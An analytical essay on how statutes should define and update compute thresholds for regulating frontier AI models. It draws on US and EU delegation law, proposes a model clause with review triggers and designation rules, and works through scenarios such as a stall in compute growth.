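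Each quarter the FCC sets the percentage of certain revenues that telecom companies must contribute. It divides the programme's projected costs by the companies' projected revenues, and a private company that administers the programme helps to prepare both forecasts. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the money raised and that the private company had too much influence.

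The Court upheld the programme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had given the FCC a clear policy to pursue and clear boundaries, and that Congress did not need to set a numerical cap. The private company's role was also lawful because the FCC kept the final decision.

An AI threshold clause with a stated purpose should pass this test. Moran's bill probably would too, since the Court has accepted phrases as broad as "public interest". But the point about private companies matters for benchmarks, because if a statute covered every model that passed a private laboratory's test, the laboratory could change who had legal duties by rewriting the test. King's proposal to add benchmarks as a second way of qualifying as a frontier model avoids this problem, because the Commerce Department would designate and update the benchmarks.

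Congress would still be wise to state how far an agency may move a threshold. In 2025, three justices wanted a stricter limit on Congress's power to delegate decisions to agencies. Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that a little-used provision let it push electricity generation away from coal. An agency that extended AI duties to hundreds of companies under a vague power might lose for the same reason.

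EU law draws the boundary differently. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled a measure that let border guards stop and search ships during joint patrols at sea. The court reasoned that rules requiring political choices, such as how far officials may interfere with people's fundamental rights, are essential and belong to the legislature. The case arose under an older procedure, but the reasoning also fits delegated acts under Article 290.

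The 10^25 FLOP figure is probably non-essential, since the legislators called it an initial threshold and ordered the Commission to update it. Replacing training compute with company revenue would be much riskier, because it would change the kind of developer the Act is meant to cover. The same objection would apply to a threshold so high that no model reached it.

The two systems also differ in how easily legislators can overrule the regulator. Either the European Parliament or the Council can, on its own, block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Congress can't give one house a similar veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an official's decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. American legislators therefore have more reason to write limits into the clause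 at the start.

### A model clause

The *Commentary* from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends judging a definition of covered models by how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention, stays clear and allows for change. These aims conflict. For example, a flexible definition gives companies less certainty, and a simple one is easier to avoid. The clause below is one possible compromise for an American statute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where "the Agency" is the regulator.

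> (1) The threshold is meant to identify models that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident ("serious harm"), however much computation their training used.

This purpose test uses a fixed level of harm, as California's law does. Its wording on computation avoids the circular definition in the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one above 10^26 FLOP. Under a literal reading, no model below that threshold can present catastrophic risk, so an official applying the definition could never identify a dangerous model that the law had missed.

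The bill's amending clause also refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which have numbers instead of letters. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists broken references like this among the obvious revisions the sponsors still have to make. Courts would probably overlook the error, but a developer could litigate over it.

> (2) The threshold is 10^26 operations, counted by the method in the Schedule. The Agency may change that method or add another measure if the new method or measure identifies models capable of serious harm more accurately, developers can apply it before training or release, and outsiders can check the result. The Agency may stop using computation as a measure after applying it alongside the new measure for a year.

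LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warns that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, so the clause lets the Agency replace the unit as well as the number. The year of overlap would show which models each measure covered and missed before anyone had to rely on the new one alone. The words "or release" allow for capability tests.

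> (3) The Agency may set the threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 operations. It may lower the threshold on credible evidence, open to examination by opposing experts, that models below it could cause serious harm or will be able to within two years. It may raise the threshold only if tests of a representative sample of the models to be exempted have produced no such evidence.

The burden of proof is higher for raising the threshold than for lowering it because the Agency can reverse a mistaken decrease, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model's weights after a mistaken increase. A lack of evidence of danger is not enough to justify an increase, because it may only mean that nobody tested the models. Developers who want an increase would therefore have a reason to submit their models for testing.

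This does make it easier to impose duties than to remove them, which supporters of a raise-only clause fear. The minimum of 10^25 limits how far the Agency could lower the threshold. Congress could also apply the lighter burden of proof only to reporting, and require stronger evidence before extending the more expensive duties.

> (4) The Agency shall begin a review every year, and also within 30 days of any of these events: (a) a model below the threshold passes a test on the Agency's published list or contributes to serious harm; (b) the number of models above the threshold falls outside the range the Agency forecast; or (c) no developer has reported a new largest training run for 12 months. Anyone may submit evidence that one of these events has occurred, and the Agency shall answer within 30 days.

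These triggers depend on events that outsiders can identify, unlike the EU's "when necessary". A developer could ask for a review if the threshold covered too many models, and an evaluator could ask if it had missed a model it should have covered.

> (5) With each decision, the Agency shall publish (a) its estimate of the probability that a model below the threshold is capable of serious harm; (b) a forecast, with a 90% range, of how many models will be above the threshold in each of the next two years; and (c) a comparison of all its earlier forecasts with what happened.

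The first of these figures shows how much risk the Agency accepted when it chose the number. Without that figure, a court or a critic would have to guess. The comparison gives the Agency's opponents a record to use against its next forecast. If three forecasts in a row have been too low, the Agency will have to explain why the fourth should be different.

> (6) If the Agency does not begin a required review on time, or does not publish a reasoned decision within six months of beginning a review, the threshold for reporting duties falls to a tenth of its current level until the Agency publishes that decision.

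Congress would make this reduction itself, in advance, so the threshold could fall below the 10^25 minimum that binds the Agency. A developer could still slow a review by flooding the Agency with material, but doing so would help bring about the lower threshold. Safety groups would have an incentive to delay reviews, because delay would extend the reporting duty. Courts could order the Agency to decide in the worst cases, and only reporting, the least burdensome duty, would expand in the meantime.

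> (7) After giving the developer 14 days to respond, the Agency may designate a model that is below the threshold on credible evidence that the model could cause serious harm. The Agency shall exempt a model that is above the threshold if its developer shows that the model could not cause serious harm. The duties continue to apply while the Agency considers a request for exemption.

Designation and rebuttal let the Agency correct how the threshold classifies a single model without changing the threshold itself. The EU AI Act has both. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as test results, the model's size and the number of its users. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic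 risk. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Allowing rebuttal is fairer to developers than a fixed definition, but it could take a lot of staff time. If 80 models exceed the threshold and developers seek exemptions for half of them, the Agency has 40 disputes to resolve. Placing the burden of proof on developers, and keeping the duties in force until the Agency decides, should discourage applications meant only to buy time. The burden of proof may also mean that a small developer with a harmless but expensive model can't afford to prove its case.

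> (8) A higher threshold applies after 30 days. A lower one applies to models whose training begins more than 90 days after the Agency announces it. Earlier models keep their status unless the Agency designates them or their developer increases their training computation by a tenth or more.

The 30 days would give opponents of an increase time to ask a court to suspend it before newly exempt developers release their models. The 90 days would let companies plan, although some would rush to begin training. The last condition would prevent a developer from starting a small run before the deadline and then extending it indefinitely under the old rule.

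### If compute growth stalls

Suppose that in January 2028 the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which is also the least compute that can produce a model capable of serious harm. Electricity or money then runs short, and nobody trains a larger model for several years, but algorithms still become three times as efficient each year.

By January 2029, a dangerous model needs only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold fixed at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would stay at 10^26 FLOP, and the Under Secretary could not lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Under the model clause, a review begins after 12 months without a larger training run. The Agency tests models below the threshold and finds one that is dangerous. If the review takes six months and the new threshold applies 90 days later, a dangerous model will by then need only about 1.5 × 10^25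 FLOP. The Agency should therefore set the threshold at that level instead of January's.

Developers would press for a higher threshold. Slower companies would keep catching up with the leaders, so the number of models above 10^26 would grow even though the largest got no larger. The Agency could exempt these models only if tests found no evidence of danger. That would be hard to show for models close to the most capable. Developers of narrow models, such as video generators, might still qualify for individual exemptions.

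If algorithms had stopped improving as well, the Agency could publish a decision to keep the threshold unchanged. The unnecessary review would have taken a few months of staff time.

The clause stops working if the stall lasts long enough. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls from 10^26 to the statutory minimum of 10^25 in a little over two years. Epoch AI's range of estimates for algorithmic progress implies between 17 months and almost four years. The Agency would then have to designate dangerous models one at a time, and it would struggle to keep up if many small developers could build them. Only Congress could lower the minimum. Congress might do better to drop training compute altogether, because a threshold that covers hundreds of harmless models for every dangerous one is a poor filter.

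A stall could also weaken the measure sooner, if developers who can't afford larger training runs shift computation to inference. The Agency could add a capability test under subsection (2), but it would first need a test that still distinguished dangerous models from safe ones.

### If a dangerous model appears below the threshold

Suppose instead that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and an outside evaluator shows that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can pass the Agency's cyberattack test. The developer has 14 days to respond, and the Agency could designate the model within about a month. It would also begin a review, reach a decision within six months and apply a lower threshold to training runs that start at least 90 days after the decision. The clause would therefore cover similar new models in about ten months.

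The European Commission could also designate the model without changing its threshold, though the model would already be above the EU's 10^25. California's ordinary process would be much slower. If the evaluator published the result in March 2027, the Department of Technology's next report would be due in January 2028, and an ordinary bill passed that year would take effect in January 2029. The legislature could act sooner if it didn't wait for the report. Moran's bill might cover the model immediately if the Secretary had already written a suitable capability threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could neither designate the model nor lower the threshold.

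Whether the Agency should lower its threshold depends on why the model is dangerous. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2028 would roughly double the number of covered models, from 81 to 165. If the danger came from unusual training data that only one company had, designation would be enough and most of the extra reports would be unnecessary. But if the danger came from a published training method, other developers would soon copy it, and the Agency would have good grounds to lower the threshold for everyone.

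Even then, ten months may be too slow. If efficiency tripled each year, the same capability would need only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the time the new threshold applied, which is below the statutory minimum. Lowering the minimum would help, but small developers would lose some of the certainty it now gives them.

The clause also depends on someone finding the danger. A developer below the threshold has no duty to test its model, and the possibility of designation gives it a reason not to. If the Agency collected compute totals only for models above a tenth of the threshold, it might not know about a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Agency could pay outside evaluators to test a sample of smaller models and protect employees who report concerns, but it would still miss some dangerous models.

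Designation has the least effect when the developer has already published the model's weights. The Agency could require the developer to report incidents and to test its next model, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.
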